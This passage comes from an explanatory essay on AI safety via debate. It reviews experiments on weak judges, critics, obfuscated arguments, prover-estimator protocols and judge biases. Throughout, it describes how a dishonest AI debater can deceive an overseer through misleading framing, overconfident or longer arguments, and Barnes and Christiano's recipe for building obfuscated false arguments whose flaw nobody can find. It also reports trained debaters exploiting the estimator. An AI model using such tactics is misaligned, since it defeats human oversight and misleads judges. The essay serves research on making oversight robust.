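Letting debaters question the user also gives the dishonest side a new opportunity. Michael and colleagues warn that a debater could persuade the judge to accept a framing that leads to an answer against the judge's own interests. For example, a debater arguing for "yes" could begin by asking, "You mean visible by any method, don't you?" A user who hadn't thought about the difference might well agree.

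## The honest debater names the flaw and the judge misses it

Judges also pick the false answer when the question is clear, as in the twelve misjudged PrOntoQA debates that Kenton and colleagues read. They attributed eleven of those failures to logical errors by the judge and one to poor arguing by the honest debater. The honest debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

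### A puzzle with every premise in view

Each puzzle gives some simple statements and asks whether a conclusion is true. The dataset supplies the correct chain of reasoning. To make a false version, Kenton and colleagues negated statements in that chain, changing "is" to "is not" or "is not" to "is". One debater then defended the correct chain and the other the false one.

These debates have no published transcripts, so the following example is invented. In the puzzle, Fae is a cat, every cat is a carnivore, every carnivore is a hunter, and no hunter is herbivorous. The question is whether Fae is herbivorous.

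1. The dishonest debater argues that Fae is a cat and not a carnivore, so she is not a hunter. The rule about hunters therefore doesn't apply to her, and she is herbivorous.
2. The honest debater replies that the puzzle makes every cat a carnivore, so the very first step is false.
3. The dishonest debater says that each step follows from the one before and that the opponent has ignored the rule about hunters.
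4. The judge chooses the false answer.

The honest debater's reply is complete. To confirm it, the judge only has to combine two short sentences from the question. A better quote wouldn't help, and another round would just repeat the point. The judge in the real debates was the same model as the debaters, so it was presumably able to follow the argument.

With only twelve cases, the true share of judge errors could be anywhere above about 60%. "Often" is also the researchers' impression, not a count. If the twelve debates came from the main experiment, where the judge gave no reasons, the researchers had to infer the faulty logic from the verdict. In that case, they couldn't have distinguished it from a preference for one speaking position. They also read only failures, so their analysis doesn't show how often the judge accepted a correct refutation.

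### Why debate depends on this step

Debate requires the judge to recognise a flaw once a debater has pointed it out, but not to find it unaided. In the prime-counting example, Bob can narrow the dispute to a single number, but a judge who can't tell whether that number is prime still has only two conflicting claims.

A simple model shows how much this limits debate. Suppose the honest debater states the flaw in a share *q* of debates, and the judge recognises a stated flaw with probability *v* and otherwise guesses. The dishonest debater then wins in a share

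(1 − *qv*) / 2

of debates. If *v* is 0.8, an honest debater who always finds the flaw still loses 10% of the time. Better debaters mainly raise *q*. They may raise *v* a little by explaining the flaw more simply, but the rest depends on the judge. The problem isn't confined to models, since judges missed a clear argument by the honest debater in 38% of the misjudged human debates of 2023.

Kenton and colleagues tried an obvious remedy, having model judges write out their reasoning before answering, but it either made no clear difference or lowered accuracy. They suggest that weaker judges relied on their own reasoning and disregarded better reasoning in the debate. Giving the judges six worked examples didn't help much either. These results come from models of early 2024, and newer judges have done better.

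### Checking a criticism or taking it on trust

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps a weaker model judge whether a proposed answer is correct. The proposer and the critic are copies of one stronger model. The critic first agrees or disagrees with the answer, and then both make speeches. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its answer without a critic. The closest equivalent to a dishonest win is when the judge accepts a wrong answer.

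The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge could see the whole problem and answer.

Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. Each F1 score combines the share of those answers the judge identifies with how often the judge is right when it gives that label. This prevents a judge from scoring well by approving everything. About 74% of the programs written by the larger Qwen model were correct, so a judge that approved them all would be about 74% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.42.

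| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic (points of macro-F1) | Judge did its own checking, no critic | Judge did its own checking, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
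| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two results are not. The two columns on the right cover only correct verdicts and show how often the judge did some work of its own, such as tracing the program, deriving the rule or building a counterexample.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post that accompanies the paper, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe two ways a judge can treat a criticism. If a critic says that a program fails on the input 3, one judge verifies the claim by working through the program with that input. Another treats the criticism as testimony and decides whether to believe the critic or the proposer, who disagrees.

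Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. The share of all tasks in which the judge accepted a wrong answer fell from 16.0% to 8.7% with the Qwen3.5-35B judge, from 18.3% to 8.3% with Gemini 3 Flash, and from 27.7% to 18.5% with Claude Opus 4.5. Judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. Kenton and colleagues found something similar in 2024 in debates where one side defended the answer it would have chosen itself. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting a wrong choice but slightly worse at accepting a right one.

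### A refutation that worked and one that missed

In one programming task, a program must build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when all the other nodes are directly below the root. The root's subtree then has *n* nodes, and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees has one. The proposer's program rejected only totals below *n*.

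Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and one easy case, filled in a table of ticks and approved the program. With a critic, the judge read that the true minimum was 2*n* − 1, worked this out for itself, and then needed only simple arithmetic to test the program on an input that neither debater had used. For three nodes and a total of 3, the program built a tree with a total of 5, so the judge rejected it.

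The paper and the post also describe a failure in a task called *Blocked Points*, where the program has to print the smallest number of grid points that must be blocked to seal off a disc of radius *n*. According to Elasky and colleagues, the critic correctly said that the program fails for *n* = 0, but the judge, gpt-oss-20B, hallucinated a line of code that handles this case.

The full transcript in the paper's appendix contradicts this account. The line is there, and the program prints the right answer for *n* = 0. The critic attacked a program that prints 4*n*, which the proposer never wrote, so the judge was right to dismiss the objection.

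The program is still wrong, for a reason nobody raised. It rounds the radius up to a power of two and multiplies by four, which happens to give the right answer for the sample radii 1, 2 and 3. For a radius of 4 it prints 16, but the right answer is 20, because 20 points in the disc each have a different neighbour outside it, and each pair needs a block. The proposer had given a false proof of its formula. The critic accepted the formula in its second speech, and the judge then used the formula to confirm the program.

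This debate is therefore a poor example of a judge ignoring a correct refutation. It does illustrate another error Elasky and colleagues describe, in which a judge checks an answer against the proposer's own rule instead of the original problem. They found this in 89–100% of cases where judges accepted a wrong answer to a logic puzzle. This check appears careful, but it can't expose a mistake in the rule.

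### What separates the judges that gained

Elasky and colleagues set two conditions for debate to help: the critic must be better than the unaided judge, and the judge must check the critic's claims. The three pairings that gained from debate met both conditions and the other two met neither, so the experiment can't show how much each condition matters.

In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic accepted wrong programs in 17.3% of tasks, while the judge did so in 13.0% when it saw only the program, so the critic could add little. With a critic, the judge did much less checking but its score hardly changed, as expected if it relied on a critic about as good as itself. The lack of improvement therefore doesn't prove that the judge dismissed many good refutations.

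The larger Qwen pairing allows a rough estimate of how often that happens. The critic accepted wrong programs in 7.2% of tasks and the judge in 8.7%. Even if the judge accepted every wrong program the critic did, it also accepted wrong programs that the critic had rejected in at least 1.5% of tasks. The critic rightly rejected programs in 19.2% of tasks, so the judge overruled it in at least about 8% of those cases. Some of the critic's objections may have named the wrong flaw, however.

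Claude Opus did all the labelling for the checking rates, and no human reviewed a sample of its labels. Each rate for the programming tasks is based on 51 to 89 transcripts, so the exact rates are uncertain, though a fall from 82% to 31% is too large to be chance.

Checking a refutation seems to take a different ability from solving the problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself but made good use of its critic, while the gpt-oss-20B judge solved 59% of the programming tasks and gained nothing. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but it fits poorly with Elasky and colleagues' summary in their post that debate helps once the judge passes a capability threshold. They report in their paper that raw judge capability doesn't predict which pairings gain.

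Judges can't always trust critics either. On the programming tasks, critics objected to a correct program in 3.0% to 10.7% of cases. One critic traced a correct program but left out a step that updates a counter and got the wrong output. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace. Such a false trace looks much like a real refutation to a judge that can't run the code.

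### A stronger judge or stricter instructions

Elasky and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-122B, which had produced the debates, judge them in place of the weaker Qwen3.5-35B. Without a critic, macro-F1 rose from 0.692 with the weaker judge to 0.805 with the stronger one. With a critic, it barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. The benefit of having a critic shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge could find for itself much of what the critic had told the weaker one.

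The weaker judge was apparently already using most of what this critic found, so to do better it would have needed a critic that found more flaws. The Gemini results suggest the same, since critic and judge each accepted wrong answers in 8.3% of tasks. For capable judges of 2026, missing a flaw the critic has named seems to be a smaller problem than the critic failing to name it. This is a clear improvement on the PrOntoQA failures of 2024, although the two experiments used different tasks and rules.

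Instructions to be sceptical had mixed effects. The original prompt told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and to trace an example before deciding. When the researchers removed these and similar instructions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge improved by 8.2 points when it judged without a critic and barely changed when it had one. The critic's real benefit for that judge is therefore probably closer to 7 points than 14. The gpt-oss-20B judge got worse without the instructions, partly because it produced more verdicts in an unreadable format.

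A judge that looks hard for errors can also find ones that don't exist. In one debate, the proposer and the critic agreed that a program was correct, and it passed all ten tests. The judge rejected it, claiming that one line would overwrite the wrong list entry whenever a certain value was −1, but the line just above prevents this.

Elasky and colleagues suggest asking the judge to name the check that would best distinguish the two sides before it gives a verdict. They haven't tested this, but it targets the step where the judge fails. In the tree debate, it would direct the judge to the case of three nodes.

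### Beliefs before and after a debate

If judges recognise good refutations, reading a debate should move them from false beliefs to true ones and rarely the other way. Carro and colleagues measured these shifts in their 2026 experiment on little-known facts. Each person judged only one debate, choosing a statement and rating their confidence before and after it.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Statistically significant |
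|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, chose the right statement in 72% of cases before the debates but did no better than chance afterwards. We would expect this if the judge found both sides equally convincing and relied on their arguments instead of its prior knowledge. Two other small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, also became less accurate, though not significantly.

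People started below 50%, so the same drift towards 50% would raise their accuracy and could account for more than half of their improvement. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 92 people, so the 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes chance.

Another group in the study provides better evidence that debate helped people. These judges' accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read a debate and before they discussed it with others, whereas drift would have lowered it slightly. The rise suggests a real benefit, although it isn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

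People were less accurate after the debate than any of the five larger models were before it. The paper's title says that humans correct their judgments and weaker AI models do not, but this doesn't mean that people are better judges. The larger models probably knew many of the facts from training and had less room to improve. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn an existing belief.

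They also tested this directly by telling models to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic. Among judges with the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1% and GPT-5.2 from 16.7% to 5.6%. GPT-5.2 had gained from debate when it started with its own beliefs, so it could evidently follow the arguments. The prompt may explain the difference. It asked judges to answer from the assigned viewpoint but also to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough, so some models may have been staying in role.

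Human judges were right more often when they were confident. In a pooled sample, 61.3% were right after the debate, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident. Discarding unsure verdicts would therefore remove some errors, but about a quarter of the remaining verdicts would still be wrong.

### Several judges

Voting can rescue a refutation that one judge misses, provided that the other judges don't miss it too. If each of three judges is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

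*p*<sup>2</sup>(3 − 2*p*).

If three judges err independently, taking their majority vote raises accuracy from 80% to about 90% and from 57.6% to about 61%, but lowers it from 40% to about 35%. In the human experiment, Carro and colleagues found that group votes were right 62.5% of the time after the debate, or 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Pooling verdicts also helped in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

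Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so voting helps them less. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some holding the true belief and some the false one, voting after a debate gave 53.8% accuracy, not significantly better than before the debate. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy.

Discussion did not help human judges either. Their accuracy was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the decline came from panels in which the majority held the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

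Without a consensus rule, a judge in the minority after the debate was more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one. In panels of three copies of the same model, 25.8% of outnumbered judges who were right switched to the wrong answer, while 17.7% of those who were wrong switched to the right one. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models, and discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues also gave the mixed judges different personal backgrounds, so it is unclear whether the mix of models or of backgrounds caused the change.

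## The false argument is too long for anyone to find its flaw

A judge who checks every criticism carefully can still pick the false answer if the honest debater has no specific criticism to make. In the prime-counting example, Bob wins because he can tell which half of Alice's count is wrong. If he knew only that her total was too high, he would have to guess which half to challenge. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019 and 2020, when they had people debate physics puzzles, and it is still unsolved in general. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in May 2025, lists a solution among the things debate needs before it can reliably reward the right behaviour in training.

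### Debates about icebergs and pipes

In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues took their puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, including the one about the iceberg with an air bubble. Debaters who understood the physics argued for the right or the wrong answer, and judges who knew much less decided between them. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

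In the first debates, the two sides exchanged free-form messages of up to 350 characters. Judges hired online rushed the work, but the debates were unreliable even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could dodge a question, or pretend not to understand it and respond with another question.

The team therefore divided debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters support their positions with two to four claims and object to the other's claims. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round, and this continues until the dispute is narrow enough for the judge to assess. The judge's verdict on the last round decides the whole debate. In a later version, a debater could give up a small part of its score to choose where the debate went next. Beth Barnes explained in a podcast interview (Filan, 2021) that an honest debater who knows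 where the mistake is can do this several times, reach the mistake and win the points back, while a dishonest debater facing a sound argument keeps giving up points and never finds a mistake.

The researchers also screened the judges, accepting only those who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

The judge treats an argument as sound if the opponent can't show a flaw in it, so a dishonest debater can win with an argument so long that nobody, including the honest debater, can find its flaw.

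### A false argument about two pipes

Barnes met the problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that both would squirt equally far if there were no friction, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual-motion machine. But the dishonest side had a neat argument for a difference:

1. Bernoulli's principle says that, at a given height, pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster.
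2. The principle applies when no energy is lost, as the question assumes.
3. Applied here, it suggests that the pressure is higher in one pipe than in the other.
4. Higher pressure makes water squirt further.
5. Water from the pipe with the higher pressure therefore squirts further.

As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where. The error is probably in step 4. If no energy is lost, the slower water's extra pressure balances the faster water's extra energy of motion, so both jets should leave at the same speed.

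A physicist could check the five steps quickly, so the flaw stayed hidden because one person lacked the knowledge to find it, not because the argument was too long. The honest side also had the perpetual-motion argument, which is simpler and might have convinced a judge. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on it because the judge would have had to weigh two whole arguments on an unfamiliar subject, and the rounds were meant to reduce the dispute to one small claim.

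### What makes an argument obfuscated

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) defined the general problem. In an obfuscated argument, a few false steps make the whole argument invalid. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are false, and the argument is too long for them to find out by searching. The honest debater also cannot convince the judge that a flaw, if there were one, would have been easy to find.

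Suppose an argument has 100 necessary steps, exactly one of which is false. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. If the judge starts out undecided between this argument and a sound one of the same length, they learn very little from each step that passes.

| Steps checked | Chance of finding the false step | Judge's credence that the argument is sound, if every checked step passes |
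|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 52.6% |
| 50 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 95 | 95% | 95.2% |

The judge has to check 95 steps to be 95% confident. A judge with enough time to do that could read the whole argument and wouldn't need the debate.

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for building such arguments. To defend a false claim *F*, the dishonest debater picks a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues for both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true. Nobody, including the dishonest debater, knows which one it is, because nobody knows whether *A* is true.

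The debater then splits both claims again, using new uncertain statements. Each split is designed to turn a true claim into two true claims, and a false claim into one true claim and one false one. After seven rounds, exactly one of the 128 claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

The method is looser in physics, but Barnes and Christiano say they could build arguments of this kind for every question they had studied, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The evidence that such arguments win debates is much weaker. The researchers published no count of debates lost this way. Barnes told Filan that they hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works, and had mostly written such arguments and looked them over. They also hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws.

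### Why the honest debater can't just say that a flaw must exist

An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can reply that one of its steps must be false, even without knowing which. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. Dishonest debaters can therefore defeat long sound arguments if the judge accepts this reply, but if the judge rejects it, they can win with long false ones.

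Barnes and Christiano illustrate the symmetry with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. A quick test shows that it has factors, without revealing what they are. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factors, and supports this with the two claims that it has none below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but would need to know something about the factors to say which. The dishonest debater can answer that there must be a mistake somewhere in the proof that the test works.

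Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a prime factor, so the failure to find a mistake is evidence that the proof is correct.

Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart, because the honest ones were long too. When the researchers partly wrote out two of the arguments, each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument filled in. The debaters barely disagreed about the individual claims at the bottom of the arguments. In their largest disagreement, one side gave a claim a probability of roughly 100% and the other gave it 96%, but judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side. People with only a layperson's grasp of physics can't judge probabilities that finely.

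An expert may still find the dishonest argument suspicious. Barnes says a mechanical argument might look fishy to her because arguments about energy are generally simpler. But she knows this from working on many physics problems, which the judge hasn't done. Honest debaters often can't present the reasoning that convinced them, and have to build a longer argument out of steps a layperson can follow. They may be no better at finding an error in that argument than in their opponent's.

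### Debating the argument itself, or writing it all out

A commenter on the post suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. One of the researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons would be hard to defend, because they might amount to a feeling that one approach to the problem gets messy and another is cleaner. A judge who couldn't assess the physics is unlikely to do better with a dispute about physicists' intuitions. Dishonest debaters could also call sound arguments obfuscated.

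Another commenter proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance. The honest debater could then quote any passage that lacked support and demand the missing sentences. The researchers accepted that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write out in full. The original hope was that debaters could establish the truth of an enormous argument by exploring a tiny part of it. The length limit shrinks the complexity class that debate is guaranteed to handle from PSPACE to MA, which roughly covers problems whose answers have a proof short enough to write down and check.

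### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the second debater an easier job. Alice, the prover, defends an answer. Bob, the estimator, only states probabilities and doesn't have to find a flaw.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
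3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice gains points if Bob's new probabilities show that his previous one was off in the direction she named, and loses points if it was off in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. When a subclaim is simple enough, the human judge settles it, and the score depends on how far off Bob was. The points at stake grow each round, so this last score matters most.

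Consider the argument with one false step in 100 again. Bob can say that each step is 99% likely to be true, but that exactly one is false, so the conclusion is certainly wrong. In an ordinary debate this reply was useless. Here Alice has to show that one of Bob's numbers is off. Suppose she picks a step and says that 99% is too low. If the step is true, she gains 0.01, and if it is false, she loses 0.99. On average she gets

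0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

She could do better if she knew that a particular step was true. But the protocol assumes that Bob's abilities are similar to hers, so he should then know it too and raise his estimate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this game. First, an honest Alice can earn at least a certain average score against any Bob if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable (a condition explained below). Second, for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with comparable computing power can hold her average score down to roughly that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Lying therefore lowers her average score, even if her false arguments are obfuscated.

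The second result holds only on average over many questions, so Alice might still get away with a lie on some of them. It also shows only that a good Bob exists. The mathematical procedure that constructs him needs the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice, and ordinary training would have to find him another way. The bound on his computation grows as 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion, so an argument with 100 steps would need at least two layers of splits.

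The main theorem in an earlier preprint also contained an error, caused by its definition of stability. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

### Which true arguments would still lose

An argument is stable if small errors about its parts can't add up to a large error about its conclusion. More precisely, it is *ρ*-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most *ε* changes the probability of the conclusion by at most *ρε*, so a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument.

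Suppose Alice claims that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn her claim, so *ρ* = 4. If an argument has 100 necessary steps, a doubt of 1% about each step can be enough to overturn the conclusion, so *ρ* = 100.

A dishonest Bob can exploit such a delicate argument even if it is sound. He claims that each of the 100 steps is 99% likely to be true and that one of them is false. Alice knows that they are all true, but whichever step she chooses, she gains only 0.01. The designers can make the earlier rewards so small that this gain matters, but then telling honesty from dishonesty takes an enormous number of debates. If the rewards are set for sturdier arguments, Alice loses with a delicate argument whether it is true or false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safe kind of mistake.

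When *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced the protocol, Barnes commented that the technical work impressed her but shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She said that a judge could always have stopped them by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the original difficulty was telling them from honest arguments. She is right that the protocol doesn't remove this difficulty. In an experiment with assigned sides, the dishonest debater would still win if the judge rejected the honest debater's only argument.

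The protocol gives honest debaters a reason to look for a stable argument, and they need only one, but how often they would find one is unknown. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stable arguments to be common in empirical science and law, where many pieces of uncertain evidence support a conclusion. One bad step can ruin a mathematical proof, so for mathematics the researchers suggest writing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Barnes and Christiano were more pessimistic in 2020, believing that many important decisions have no justification short or sturdy enough to verify.

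### Simpler rules and a limit on all such rules

In October 2026, four of the same researchers proposed simpler rules in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Bob then calculates *ρ*, which measures how sensitive her argument is to errors. If *ρ* is above an agreed limit, she loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with odds calculated from the structure of the argument, so he doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. The debate continues with that subclaim until the judge settles the last one.

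For example, Alice might claim that most of 99 published papers support a modelling assumption, and that 66 of them do. If fewer than half really do, at least 17 of those 66 don't, so checking one of the 66 at random exposes a lie about a quarter of the time. If the argument has three such layers, Bob catches her in at least about one debate in 64. Over about 190 debates, he has a 95% chance of catching her at least once. Checking everything would take 99<sup>3</sup>, or about 970,000, checks.

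If Alice says 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single mistake would overturn her majority. Bob would have to check all 50, so she loses under the rules even if she is right.

These rules improve on prover-estimator debate because the guarantee covers each question separately and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. The researchers also prove that if the most stable way of splitting a question has sensitivity *ρ* in each of *d* layers, then any rules that use the judge only by asking for verdicts need on the order of *ρ<sup>d</sup>* verdicts. Better rules of this kind therefore can't make long, delicate arguments practical to judge. Avoiding this limit would require knowing something about how the judge reaches verdicts, or perhaps exploiting the limits on Alice's computing power.

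In the mathematics, the judge's final verdicts are also correct by definition, although real judges often err. Under the new rules an honest Alice never loses, so a single loss would prove her answer false. But if the judge were wrong 1% of the time, an honest Alice would have about an 85% chance of losing at least one of 190 debates. Experimenters would have to compare loss rates instead, and a rate of 1% is hard to tell from one in 64, or about 1.6%.

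### An early test with small models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on questions from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset used in the hidden-story experiments. They report that the debates consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. The researchers attribute the failure to a mismatch between theory and training, since training may not find a game's best strategy.

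That explanation fits the gap in the proof, since the proof shows that a good Bob exists but not how to train him. The test is still weak, because both players started from Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest language models in common use, and the untrained estimator sometimes didn't produce a valid probability. Guan and Hou say the failure isn't merely due to insufficient scale, but that is hard to establish with models this small.

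They also tried to meet the stability condition by taking a majority vote of several checks on the final subclaim. This makes the last verdict more reliable, but it does not make the prover's argument stable. Their result suggests that the protocol is hard to train, but is little evidence of whether it would work between capable models that make stable arguments.

### Why the reading-comprehension debates escaped the problem

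Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their 2023 debates, and they tagged only one of the 24 misjudged human debates as too confusing for an attentive judge. Their set-up makes such arguments hard to build. Both debaters had read the whole story, so an honest debater who doubted a claim could look for the line that contradicted it. In a debate about physics, there is no text that must contain the answer. Every annotator with unlimited time had also answered the debate questions in the study correctly, which suggests that the questions didn't depend on expertise that is hard to put into words.

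The turn limits also left little room for a long argument. An argument with 100 steps won't fit into 750 characters, and the debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average. The physics rules gave each side very little space too, but each round expanded only one small part of a much larger argument.

The debaters' effort may matter as much as the other conditions. The physics researchers spent months looking for strategies that would break their rules, while the 2023 debaters were trying to win particular debates. One of the physics researchers commented on their post that people may not be naturally good at this strategy, though AI models might be. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them prevented the problem.

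Irving, commenting on the 2025 announcement, argued that later experiments had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem. The closest case in the recent AI debates is *Blocked Points*, the programming task in which nobody found the error in the proposer's false proof. But the critic in that task came to accept the formula, whereas an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument knows the conclusion is wrong.

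## The judge follows confidence, length or position

A judge can also pick the false answer for reasons that have little to do with the evidence, such as which debater wrote more, sounded surer or spoke first. Michael and colleagues tagged errors of style and intuition in a few lost debates. But to measure such a bias, researchers have to change one feature of a debate and see whether the verdict changes.

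Such a bias doesn't automatically favour the dishonest debater. Suppose a judge goes by position alone in a share *b* of debates and is otherwise right with probability *a*. If the honest debater is equally likely to be in either position, the judge's accuracy is

(1 − *b*)*a* + *b*/2.

Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when it follows the arguments, but decides 20% of debates by position alone. Its verdicts in those debates are no better than a coin toss, so its overall accuracy is 82%, and dishonest wins rise from 10% to 18%. Length and tone can do more harm than position because a debater can choose them. If only the dishonest debater exploits them, the judge may do worse than chance in the affected debates.

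### Biases in model judges

Khan and colleagues looked for these biases in the model judges of their 2024 debates. They had noticed that arguments revised with a critic's help won more often but were also much longer, so the improvement might have come from length alone. They therefore ran a tournament on 291 questions in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo wrote arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words. The debaters' Elo ratings rose markedly with the word count. Khan and colleagues conclude that the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, favoured longer arguments even when they were worse. But longer arguments can also contain more evidence, and the tournament didn't control for that.

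To test the effect of position, each model judged every transcript twice, with the two answers swapped the second time. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy depended most on the order, while GPT-4-Turbo's was about as stable as that of human judges. GPT-4-Base, which hasn't been trained to act as an assistant, always chose the first answer. When swapping the answers reversed GPT-4-Turbo's verdict, its confidence should have been close to 50%. It was less confident on average in these cases, but its confidence was still above 98% in about a quarter of them.

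GPT-4-Turbo was also overconfident in general, whereas people who judged the same transcripts were underconfident. Overconfidence makes errors harder to filter out, although it doesn't change which answer wins. Discarding unsure verdicts halved the error rate with human judges, but this works less well when a judge is nearly certain of its wrong verdicts too.

Finally, the judges accepted quotes that the software had failed to find in the story. Khan and colleagues took debates on 150 questions and changed only the marks on one side's quotes, from verified to unverified. With the original instructions, this made no difference to the judge's accuracy. After they explained the marks more carefully and told the judge to consider them, accuracy was high when the dishonest debater's quotes were marked unverified and low when the honest debater's were.

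This solved one problem but made the judge depend on the marks. The software ignores punctuation and capitalization but otherwise requires an exact match, so an honest debater who gets one word wrong receives the same mark as a dishonest debater who invents a whole sentence.

### Why quotes alone worked better

Khan and colleagues' model judge did best when it saw quotes without arguments. This is probably because a quote has to come from the story, which usually contains better support for the true answer. In an argument, the dishonest debater can make any claim about who is speaking or what a character intends, and the judge has no way to check it.

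If the debaters in the Tangier debate had only been able to quote, neither could have falsely claimed that Paul speaks the line about tourists. But the honest debater couldn't have denied that he speaks it either, and would still have needed to quote a line such as "Paul frowned".

Another, simpler reason may be that a turn containing only quotes fits in more of the story, so the judge needs less help from the debaters. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations. It also used GPT-4-Turbo in every role, so people might not benefit in the same way. Thirteen of the 16 human judges who answered a survey said they already relied mostly on the quotes. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiment because they are more natural for people to read and closer to how people use AI models.

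### The same case in a different style

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tested the effect of tone using five small open models and questions from TruthfulQA. One copy of a model explained the right answer neutrally, and another defended a wrong answer forcefully and emotionally, without admitting any doubt. A third copy then chose between them, with no rebuttals. This design doesn't fully isolate the effect of tone, which would require keeping the claims fixed and changing only the wording.

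One example question asks for the word that follows "Real" in the name of a historic Spanish football club that plays in white and black and was a founder of La Liga. The right answer is Real Unión. The false argument is "It is the legendary club, Real Madrid!!" Real Madrid was also a founder, so only the colours rule it out. The judges were especially prone to confident mistakes in this category of question.

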